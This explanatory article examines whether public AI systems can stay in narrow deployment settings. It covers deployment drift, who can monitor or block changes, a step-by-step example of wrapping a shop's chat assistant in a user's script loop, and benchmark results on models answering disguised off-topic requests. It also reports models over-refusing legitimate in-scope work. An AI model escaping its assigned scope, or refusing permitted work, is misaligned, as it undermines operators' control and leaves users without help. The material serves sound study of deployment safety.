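# Can AI systems used by the public be kept in narrow deployment environments?

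## What a narrow deployment environment is and who controls it

A narrow deployment environment limits an AI system to a stated purpose by restricting who uses it, what inputs reach it, what actions it can take, and how long it runs without a person involved. A general chatbot, which anyone can ask for anything, is the opposite. Older fields have similar concepts. Carmakers design an automated driving feature for an operational design domain, which is a set of conditions such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Product law attaches duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider declares.

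Some safety arguments depend on an AI system staying in the limited setting for which its makers built and tested it. A company that releases a system to the public cannot count on this, because users bring new requests, businesses connect new tools, and programmers build software around the underlying model to let it act on its own. Whether anyone can keep the system in that setting depends on what the limits are and who controls each of them.

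### The four limits in a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders and returns. Only signed-in customers can use it. It receives their typed messages, their order records and the shop's returns policy. It can look up an order and write a reply, and after each reply it stops until the customer writes again.

An assistant's scope is the set of requests and actions that its stated purpose allows. If a customer asks a shop's assistant for help with a Python script, the request is harmless but out of scope. Developers mostly try to prevent harm and leave the shop to decide what is in scope.

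Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer two five-step scales for classifying such an assistant. They define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. The agency scale runs from working only on text the system is given, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person, from carrying out single commands to running by itself while somebody watches. The shop's assistant has read-only agency and the lowest autonomy.

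Safin and Balta argue that the two scales are linked. A person who is less involved catches fewer errors, so a system that runs alone needs tighter limits on what it can do. They base this on design reasoning, illustrate it with two public-sector examples, and assume no formal relationship between the scales.

### What the assistant consists of

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that the usual definitions blur the line between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as an architecture and its trained parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers set during training. A system is then the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

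The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the model. The operator is the business that builds a product on it, here the shop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same division in its guidance on whom Claude should serve: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model), and the end users.

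To look up an order, the model needs a tool, which is a function it can call. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. The model writes the call, and the shop's software carries it out and returns the result. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies specialised tools, memory and access to services, according to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). An affordance is anything the system can do in its setting as a result, such as run code, send email or spend money.

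People disagree about when a system becomes an agent. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, with one from Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a test that is easier to apply, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. By that test, the shop's assistant is already an agent, though a modest one.

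*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts the parts into a single expression:

S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system operates, including the actions that environment allows, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing any one of them produces a different S. New commands in the harness can change what the system does while the weights stay the same. The shop's M is a general model that can also write code, poems and legal letters, so the assistant's narrowness comes almost entirely from H, E and U. A test of the assistant is therefore evidence about one configuration, which is easy to change.

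### How each party can widen the setting

If the shop's software passes every message to the model, a customer who asks for code will probably get it, without needing any technical skill. The usage domain, the kind of task people use the system for, has then shifted even though nobody changed the product.

The shop adds a refund tool. This one function moves the assistant from read-only access to the top step of Safin and Balta's scale of agency, because a payment is hard to reverse. The assistant would rank lower if it could only file a pending refund for an employee to amend or release. Requiring an employee to approve a real payment would not lower its rank, because Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. If the shop later turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking anyone to confirm each step, it also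 loosens the limit on the assistant acting alone.

Then a software firm offers to connect the shop's email to the assistant. Once it is connected, anyone who knows the shop's email address can send text to the model, so the sign-in page no longer limits who can reach it. If the connection allows sending, the assistant can also send email. Data also leaves through this connection. OpenAI warns its API customers that remote tool servers are third-party services, and that data sent to them is subject to those services' own retention policies.

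Finally, the developer replaces the model with a stronger one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that better base models can multiply what complex scaffolds achieve, so the new model may be able to do more with the same refund tool and email connection than the old one could. They add that developers try to anticipate such gains before release but cannot predict every use.

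These four steps are examples of deployment drift, which means changes after release in what a system is used for, what it is connected to or how independently it runs. None requires bad intent, and the shop would probably advertise three as improvements.

### Who can see a change and who can block it

Who controls the deployment environment depends on where the model runs. Under hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and a business such as a shop sends requests to it. With open weights, anyone can download the model files, run them and alter them.

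A developer that hosts its own model sees much of the text users exchange with it. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and responses. It can let approved customers exclude their content from these logs, but those customers then become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies.

But text shows only part of a product. Anthropic can analyse single tool calls that arrive through its API, but it has no reliable way to join separate requests into one session, and it cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place. It would see the shop's assistant call a refund tool without knowing whether any money was paid or whether an employee later checked the refund. It can follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding product.

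The power to block is similarly uneven. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and can cut off an organisation that keeps sending high-risk ones. It can also block a single end user if the operator attaches a stable identifier to that person's requests, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Its blocks on individual users currently concern suspicious biological or chemical activity, so the customer's Python script would not trigger one.

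The shop has the reverse problem, since it controls its own tools but not the model. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) includes an audit of an operator in this position. The operator has partial control over data, infrastructure and interactions but none over the model, which the vendor may update.

Selling a model through a cloud company can change who sees users' prompts and outputs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention* as of November 2026, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days and may have staff review them. AWS does not pass them to Anthropic, although Anthropic makes the human review a condition of access. AWS does not keep prompts or outputs from the older Claude Opus 4.8.

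By contrast, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers in June had to agree to send prompts and outputs to the developer, and AWS's launch post gave them the command for doing so. The parties able to see a Bedrock shop's data could thus have changed within half a year without any change to the shop's product. The developer's use rules still bind such a shop, as AWS reminds public-sector customers, and AWS may suspend access under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* terms.

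Gateways, which pass many customers' requests on to a developer's model, hide more from the developer. According to DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a column in the Chinese trade press, many users share one access key, so OpenAI sees a single caller and can only act against the whole key. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that gateways offering direct access would need OpenAI's approval from 20 November. Apps that only use a model in their own features, such as the shop's, would not.

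A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer that releases open weights loses all of these controls over downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms or build it into an agent without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts some of this freedom as a benefit, since organisations can adapt a model and run it where sensitive data must stay on the premises.

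Open weights can even give the shop firmer control, because it sees every request and no vendor can replace the model it runs. But there is no longer any outside check on the shop itself.

| Change | Developer hosts the model | Cloud company or gateway in between | Shop runs open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for code | **See:** shop; developer, if it keeps logs. **Block:** shop; developer, if the request breaks its rules | **See:** shop; intermediary, if it keeps logs; developer, depending on the arrangement. **Block:** shop; intermediary, under its terms | **See and block:** shop |
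| Shop adds a refund tool | **See:** shop; developer sees calls in its logs, not payments. **Block:** shop; developer, by cutting off access | **See:** shop; intermediary may see calls. **Block:** shop; intermediary, by cutting off access | **See and block:** shop |
| Software firm connects email | **See:** shop and software firm; developer sees text that reaches the model. **Block:** shop, software firm or developer | **See:** shop and software firm; intermediary may see text. **Block:** shop, software firm or intermediary | **See and block:** shop and software firm |
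| Developer ships a stronger model | **See:** developer; shop, if told or if it tests. **Block:** developer; shop, by keeping an older version while the developer offers it | **See:** developer and intermediary; shop, if told or if it tests. **Block:** developer or intermediary; shop, while an older version remains on offer | **See:** everyone, at release. **Block:** shop, by keeping its old copy |

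### When a limit is enforceable

A limit is enforceable only when people can state it precisely and observe breaches, and some party has both the power and a lasting reason to stop them.

Limiting a shop's assistant to "only questions about orders and returns" leaves unclear whether it may answer a customer who asks if a jacket will shrink in the wash. A few lines of code, by contrast, can check that the assistant refunds at most 50 euros, to the card used for payment, on orders less than 30 days old. Limits on actions tend to be easier to state than limits on topics, which helps a shop that worries more about losing money than about off-topic answers.

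Monitoring how a system is used conflicts with customers' privacy. AWS grants customers in one safeguards programme zero retention of their Claude Fable 5 traffic until the end of 2026. A bank or hospital might well want this, but it leaves less for a reviewer to find. How quickly a provider stops a system also matters. OpenAI warns an organisation about repeated high-risk requests and usually allows seven days before it ends access. That may be reasonable for a business with one misbehaving user, but ending access does not reverse a refund paid on the first day.

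Having a reason to act is the least technical of the conditions and perhaps the least stable. A shop that pays for each request has a motive to turn away people who want free programming help, whereas the developer earns money from the same traffic. But a developer can also have a financial motive to enforce limits. The DoNews columnist reads OpenAI's approval rule for gateways largely as a defence of revenue against cheap resellers, though OpenAI referred in its announcement to maintaining safeguards around its models. If the columnist is right, enforcement will last as long as the resellers hurt sales.

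A limit on deployment can be written in a contract or built into the product, and the two are enforced differently. OpenAI's terms for app developers contractually forbid apps from transferring money through its services. Under its *Service terms*, OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review or remove third-party applications. Under the same terms, users decide what access and authority to give agents and are responsible for what the agents do. The Bedrock review requirement is built into the product, so if a customer has not switched on the required setting, AWS returns an error and the model does not run.

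An instruction to discuss only orders works only to the extent that the model follows it. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which is a pause at a fixed step whatever the model has produced, from an escalation, in which the agent itself decides to stop and ask. OpenAI tells customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to use what amounts to a checkpoint, reviewing every proposed tool call against the approved scope before it runs and refusing the call when no review is available. Customers have to build this themselves, because OpenAI's approval covers access to the model and does not configure the tools or the scope.

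Contracts are weakest when the developer cannot cut off access to the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence prohibited. Built-in limits restrain only people who cannot edit the product. If a shop's AI system has no refund tool, customers cannot use it to get refunds, but the shop can add the tool at any time. The only remaining restraints on the shop are then its contract with the developer and whatever the developer notices in the logs.

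## Arguments that narrow settings can last and arguments that they cannot

A shop that tries its assistant on a thousand questions about orders learns how the assistant answers questions about orders. Concluding from this that the assistant is safe to release takes a further argument, which has three premises:

1. A system trained in only a few kinds of environment learns little general planning.
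2. A system behaves as it did in testing while its inputs stay like those in the tests.
3. Developers can keep the inputs that way after release.

If all three premises are true, the test results carry over to the public product, and even a system with bad habits could do little with them. The first two concern training and generalisation. Whether a public system can stay in a narrow setting is a question about the third, which depends on what customers, businesses and developers do.

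The first premise does not describe today's public assistants. Developers train one broad model on text about nearly everything, because adapting it to a new job costs far less than training a new model for each job. The narrowness then comes from the software and rules around the model, as with the shop's assistant. This makes the third premise more important, because the model behind a shop's assistant might work out how to use a payment system if somebody connected it to one, while an old translation program could do little with it.

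### Drexler on bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most developed case that AI can stay narrow. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and that one of those services would be the development of new ones. Many researchers had instead expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single self-improving agent with general abilities.

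He argued that strong optimisation narrows a system. A bus will never set a speed record, because its engineers designed it to carry passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise an AI system for using computing resources and for having effects outside its task, off-task abilities count against it and training will tend to exclude them. A system also cannot use information that never reaches it. Engineers can be confident that a vision network cannot prove theorems even if they have no idea how it represents what it has learned.

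Drexler thought a narrow service could draw on broad knowledge. Translation benefits from knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives, yet a translation system only turns one string of text into another. Google had trained a single network with 278 million parameters to handle 12 language pairs, and it still only translated text.

That example reads differently now, because today's chat models also turn one string into another, but the second string can be a legal letter or a command for a computer. Google's system stayed narrow because its training covered only translation, whereas a general model can translate or write code, depending on the request. Unused abilities still waste computing power, and a firm with one high-volume job may find a smaller, specialised model worth the trouble. For most firms, though, renting a broad model is cheaper than commissioning a narrow one, and the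 broad model comes with abilities they don't need.

Drexler's argument about incentives depends less on how developers train models. He saw little practical demand for an agent with every ability, because buyers want particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. He also did not expect competition to force people to give up important decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. The exception was fast "tactical" actions, such as missile guidance and financial trading, where those who wait for a person to decide may lose.

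A single refund looks tactical in this sense, and the shop's refund policy looks strategic. So even on Drexler's account, the shop may well stop approving each refund individually while its managers keep control of the policy.

He also conceded that people can combine services into complex agents, including fully general ones. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought that someone would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it. He claimed that bounded services could supply what people need, which is a weaker claim than saying that services will stay bounded once the public has them.

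### Shevlane on hosting the model

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, looked for limits in how developers give people access to a system, whereas Drexler looked mostly at how developers build it. A developer can keep the model file, which people could otherwise copy, and sell use of the model as a tool. The developer can then impose use controls, which set who may use the system and for what. It can protect these with controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot alter the model or build a copy without the restrictions.

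Suppose a developer does not want anyone to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Vetting is of little use if anyone can download the model.

Holding back part of the software is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot did not work without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had the full version. Shevlane concluded that no amount of disclosure gives users just enough knowledge for the good uses of a technology.

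His example closest to the shop uses GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots built on it, but its 2021 documentation indicated that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A programmer could build one by placing each user's question below a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. In one sample, the chatbot declined to name a presidential candidate because the question was not about mathematics. The programmer hoped the model would continue the pattern, and OpenAI could read the prompts to see whether the product had become broader than promised.

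Shevlane's controls target harmful uses, so they don't necessarily stop harmless out-of-scope requests. He acknowledged the concern that developers with a commercial interest in selling AI would make poor decisions about access. He proposed placing hosting within a wider system of rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Without such rules, much depends on what the host wants, and OpenAI has since built its business on its own open-ended chatbot.

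### Gwern on the pull towards autonomy

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that people will not be content with AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came up with the idea of a "tool AI" and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the best action itself.

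Gwern's economic argument starts from the delay that a person adds to a process. If the person's part takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast (Amdahl's law). Say the shop's assistant prepares a refund in 10 seconds and an employee takes 120 seconds to check it. Even an infinitely fast assistant would raise the number of refunds per hour by only about 8 per cent, whereas dropping the check would multiply it by 13. If the assistant took 60 seconds, dropping the check would triple the number. The faster the assistant becomes, the more the shop gains by removing the employee's check.

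People can also become the weaker part of a human-AI team. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players at first chose most moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because its rules are fixed and everyone can see who won, whereas an employee checking refunds may know something about a customer that no record contains.

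Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose not to act, and it does better wherever action helps. For example, an agent can choose what to learn from. On a toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, while one that takes examples as they come needs on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

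Most of Gwern's examples are choices made during training or inside a single computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, so they bear less on deployment than they seem to. A developer could use every one of these methods and still sell an assistant that only answers questions about returns. The case that narrow settings cannot last therefore rests mainly on the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same observation that AI companies build agents because users want them.

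Gwern conceded that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Turning the shop's assistant into an agent

Karnofsky found it reassuring that working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, because a programmer can then choose to display the answer. A commenter in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* drew the opposite lesson, that if the two steps are separate, anyone can turn the tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan". This is the composition argument, which holds that anyone who can write a program that reads a model's output can put the model in a loop that acts on that output.

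An agent's loop only repeats an ordinary tool call. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the harness adds each result to the model's next input, and the task ends when the model replies without a tool call. The glossary of *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a chat interface by this closed loop between generating text and executing it.

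Suppose the shop has not yet given its assistant a refund tool, and a customer who can program wants help sorting the files on her laptop.

1. She signs in and writes a script that types messages into the shop's chat window and reads the replies.
2. The script's first message describes the files and asks for one command, on a line of its own, as a sensible next step.
3. If the assistant goes along with this, the script finds the line and runs the command on her laptop.
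4. The script sends the result back as the next message and asks for another command.
5. It continues until a reply contains no command.

All of the shop's limits still hold. A signed-in customer is using the assistant, which receives typed messages, has only an order-lookup tool, and stops after each reply. But the customer has used a script to wrap the shop's entire product in a second harness, with her laptop as the environment. Together, the script and the assistant form an agent that edits files and can run all night.

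She still cannot make it pay her a refund, because the shop has given it no function for that. Composition expands what a user can do on her own side, but it doesn't give her access to the shop's money.

The shop could build a loop from its own side with less effort by replacing the customer with a timer that sends "deal with the next open complaint" every minute, and adding the refund function.

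O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, puts such loops into mathematical form. A function *p* turns the current state *x* of the system into a prompt, the model *M* returns a reply, and a harness function *h* combines the state and the reply to produce the next state:

x(t+1) = h( x(t), M( p( x(t) ) ) )

This expression does not include what *M* was built for. *M* only has to return a reply, but the range of possible replies matters a good deal. If *M* can answer only "eligible" or "not eligible", the harness has at most two possible next states at each turn, while free text allows vastly more. O'Connor proves that if the harness runs each reply as a program, *M*'s reply can set up any agent design that a computer could run.

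In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no general method can certify in advance that a combined system will stay within its limits. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and then runs a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether the agent will do something dangerous requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program and input. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that known methods can take exponentially longer as the system grows. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are provably safe separately can be unsafe together.

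These proofs concern agents that can run arbitrary programs, so a simple check such as the shop's 50-euro limit on refunds still works. But the customer's laptop can run any program, so nobody can offer the same assurance about her script.

### What composition requires

A composed agent needs a capable enough model, access to its output, and someone willing to pay for each turn of the loop.

A host can do little to restrict access without spoiling the product, since a script can read whatever a customer can read. Quotas would slow the script down. A fixed menu of answers would stop it almost completely but would make the assistant much less helpful.

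Lack of ability was once a more serious obstacle. One reply in the online discussion objected that planning and acting are not fully separate. This is partly right, because a plan that satisfies a human reader may leave out steps that a machine needs. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) examines a related weakness in agents that take whatever action a model predicts a capable agent would take. For example, a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can be used to play chess. Such an agent may still choose badly, however good the predictions are. The paper demonstrates this with simple models and synthetic data, and shows that further training helps.

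A host can refuse to let users do that further training, but developers now do it themselves and sell models that are good at using tools. O'Connor gave six models a new programming language that none had been trained on. Each solved at least 12 of 32 command-line tasks with it, though several models frequently ended in errors. A harder exercise required a model to delegate work to other running copies. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22. Because this obstacle can shrink so much between model releases, it is weak support for a safety argument.

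The need to pay for usage may protect the shop better than any of its technical limits. The shop pays for every turn of the customer's loop and will eventually notice the bill. The customer also has little reason to go to this trouble, since she can buy access to a general model that hasn't been instructed to discuss only orders. The shop's product may therefore stay narrow largely because people who want an agent go elsewhere. This doesn't help a developer whose safety argument was about the model, because the customer can get the same model outside the shop.

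### What hosting requires

Hosting helps keep a system in a narrow setting only if the host can detect other uses and wants to stop them. Requests from the customer's loop reach the developer mixed in with the shop's ordinary traffic, and her files look like text she typed. A steady stream of computer commands might reveal what she is doing if someone looked, but a developer that cannot link separate requests into one session may see only hundreds of unremarkable questions.

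The developer also has less reason than the shop to intervene, because it earns money from the loop. The pressure Gwern describes makes this worse, since a developer that forbids autonomous use may lose customers to one that permits it. Shevlane's controls stop people from copying the developer's own model, but they cannot stop a rival from offering a similar one on looser terms. A host that fears legal liability, or fears helping someone build a weapon, has a reason to give up the revenue, and hosting the model then gives it real power to intervene.

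### What each side predicts

The two sides expect different things from the record of public AI products.

| Evidence | If narrow settings last | If they erode |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | Models decline them, even when users persist | Many users get what they ask for |
| New scaffolds | They add little to what the developer tested | Outsiders get much more from the same weights |
| Usage domains | Use stays close to the stated purpose | Use spreads to new kinds of task |
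| Tools and approval | Operators add few tools, and people keep confirming important steps | Tools accumulate, and people turn on auto-approve |
| Developers' rules | Hosts keep their rules when this costs them money | Hosts loosen their rules when competitors do |

Some observations would be consistent with both sets of arguments. Drexler expected people to hand over fast tactical actions, so an assistant that only issues refunds, even unsupervised, would still be one of his bounded services. If the same assistant later gained access to email, purchasing and the ability to run code, that would be evidence against his view.

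Gwern's position is harder to test, because regulation can hold back pressure without removing it. But it implies that people will drop their checks first where checking is slow and mistakes have minor consequences, and that they will drop more of them as the models get faster.

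## Tests of whether models keep to an assigned purpose

The cheapest way for a shop to narrow its assistant is to state the assistant's purpose in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the shop's software places before every conversation. If models reliably followed such instructions, a shop could rent a broad model and still offer a narrow product. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models follow them, mostly by giving a model a narrow job and then asking it for something else.

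### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) built 21 single-purpose assistants, including ones for a bank, medical scheduling and a human-resources department. Each was a general model with a detailed system prompt that set out what the assistant should and should not answer, gave rules for resisting attempts to override the instructions, and supplied a stock reply for out-of-scope requests.

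Lei and colleagues then gave every assistant three sets of questions. The first contained 50 in-scope questions, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked. The second contained 3,351 off-topic exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, accounting and virology. For the third, a language model reworded the same exam questions to look like requests the assistant was supposed to handle. They tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English.

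Explaining astronomy to a bank's customer harms nobody, so the test measures whether a model stays within its assigned purpose, separately from whether it avoids harm.

A model could refuse every off-topic question by refusing everything, so the score also counts in-scope questions. Let *A* be the percentage of in-scope questions that a model accepts, and *R* the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded off-topic questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower number than an ordinary average does:

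Score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

A model that refuses everything scores zero. GPT-5 accepted 99.05 per cent of in-scope questions, and it refused 98.38 per cent of the plain off-topic questions and 63.35 per cent of the reworded ones:

R = (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87

Score = 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04

These are the English results for the closed models and for four of the open-weight ones, all in per cent except the score:

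| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
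| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

In 2025, an operator could buy a model that kept to its assigned purpose almost all the time, even when users disguised their requests. The smaller, cheaper models from the same three companies, which operators trying to save money are likely to choose, did much worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92 per cent of undisguised off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 70B almost always answered off-topic questions when users disguised them.

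Having models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve their scores. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models, with and without this reasoning, and five scored lower with it. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 71.61 to 34.17, perhaps because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to justify an answer. But the 30-billion-parameter version rose from 65.10 to 88.64, the best English result of any open-weight model before the researchers tried any fixes.

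Some of the reworded questions were evidently harder or less clear than the originals. Five open-weight models got 81 to 85 per cent of the original exam questions right but only 67 to 71 per cent of the versions reworded for the bank, even though a language model that checked the pairs judged the content identical in about 98.5 per cent of cases. This is a reason not to read much into small differences between models, but it can hardly explain why Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 70 per cent to 4 per cent.

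A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its assigned purpose. Lei and colleagues got flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer a coding question outside their assigned job by transforming the request in another way, which they withheld.

All these scores are out of date, because the developers have since released several newer models. Rewording a request can still change how a newer model responds, however. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a discriminatory request that Claude Opus 4.8 refused in its standard benchmark form, and a variant of the same request that exposed inconsistent behaviour. That example concerns harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the newer model would go off-topic if a shop deployed it.

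### What one off-topic answer does to the rest of a conversation

Most of these results come from single questions rather than the conversations customers have. Lei and colleagues therefore tested conversations, using the human-resources assistant and five open-weight models. They began each conversation with a reworded question that the model was known to accept, then asked the off-topic questions again.

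Llama-3.3's refusals of plain questions in this role fell from 99.60 to 52.99 per cent, and its refusals of reworded questions fell from 68.92 to 2.79 per cent. Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain questions, but Mistral's refusals of reworded ones fell from 92.92 to 29.17 per cent. Qwen-3 30B held up best, though its refusal rate for reworded questions still fell by 25 percentage points. If a shop notices an off-topic answer, it could limit the damage by starting a new conversation.

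When acting as the banking assistant, most of the five models became less likely to refuse an off-topic request after a series of ordinary banking questions.

Llama-3.3 refused 69 per cent of the reworded questions as a human-resources assistant, but only 4 per cent on average across all 21 assistants. A model's refusal rate can evidently vary widely with the job it is given, so an operator can't predict how its own product will behave from the model's overall score.

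### Fixes that turn customers away

Lei and colleagues tried two fixes that add a line of text after the user's message. One directs the model back to its system prompt. The other asks the model to restate the question in its shortest form before responding, which strips away some of the disguise. The effects in English varied enormously, as these before-and-after figures show:

| Model and fix | In-scope accepted | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
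|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, back to the prompt | 99.62 → 98.29 | 4.21 → 85.43 | 53.93 → 94.99 |
| GPT-5, back to the prompt | 99.05 → 98.19 | 63.35 → 73.36 | 89.04 → 91.89 |
| GPT-5, restate the question | 99.05 → 98.40 | 63.35 → 74.52 | 89.04 → 92.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, restate the question | 96.67 → 81.93 | 37.32 → 70.56 | 79.90 → 83.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, back to the prompt | 96.67 → 56.57 | 37.32 → 93.81 | 79.90 → 71.44 |
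| Gemma-3 27B, back to the prompt | 73.71 → 37.14 | 18.21 → 69.30 | 63.78 → 51.19 |

Adding one line raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 points with almost no downside, but the same line made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away 43 per cent of in-scope questions. The effect was even larger for Mistral 24B in Hindi, where its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 66.57 to 18.57 per cent.

Longer system prompts involved a similar trade-off between accepting in-scope questions and refusing off-topic ones. When Mistral was given only the first of eight paragraphs, it accepted 90.57 per cent of in-scope questions and refused 6.76 per cent of reworded off-topic ones. With all eight paragraphs, it accepted 71.73 per cent and refused 76.60 per cent.

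The score rewards refusals that a shop may not value. A shop loses a sale when its assistant rejects a question about a return, but only a fraction of a cent when the assistant answers one about astronomy. Given Flash-Lite's results, most shops would remove the extra line and accept that the assistant will answer some off-topic questions.

Some models refuse legitimate work without such prodding. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark on cultural norms, Claude Haiku 4.5 frequently declined to take part, replying that its job was software development. It evaded about 20 per cent of the test, while none of the other 20 models evaded more than 0.9 per cent. A measure that counted only refusals would have wrongly rated the model as very good at keeping to its assigned purpose.

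### Training a model to do less

Instead of instructing a broad model to stay narrow, an operator can try to train the breadth out of it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this, partly because shopping bots had been giving out coding advice. They used small open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters, and tested these methods:

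- **System prompt:** an instruction to answer only certain kinds of request.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples, in which the model learns to do in-scope tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else.
- **Preference training:** further training on pairs of replies, in which the model learns to favour the right one. The version here was direct preference optimisation.
- **Probe:** a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether the model may answer.
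- **Circuit Breakers:** training that pushes the model's internal activity on out-of-scope requests away from its usual pattern, so that the model can no longer produce a sensible answer.

In one experiment they limited a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to mathematics and programming tasks. The training examples of out-of-scope requests covered six kinds of task, such as summarising news and writing stories. The researchers then tried kinds that the training had left out, including general requests such as recipes. The table gives average refusal rates:

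| Method | Legitimate requests | Out-of-scope kinds used in training | New out-of-scope kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

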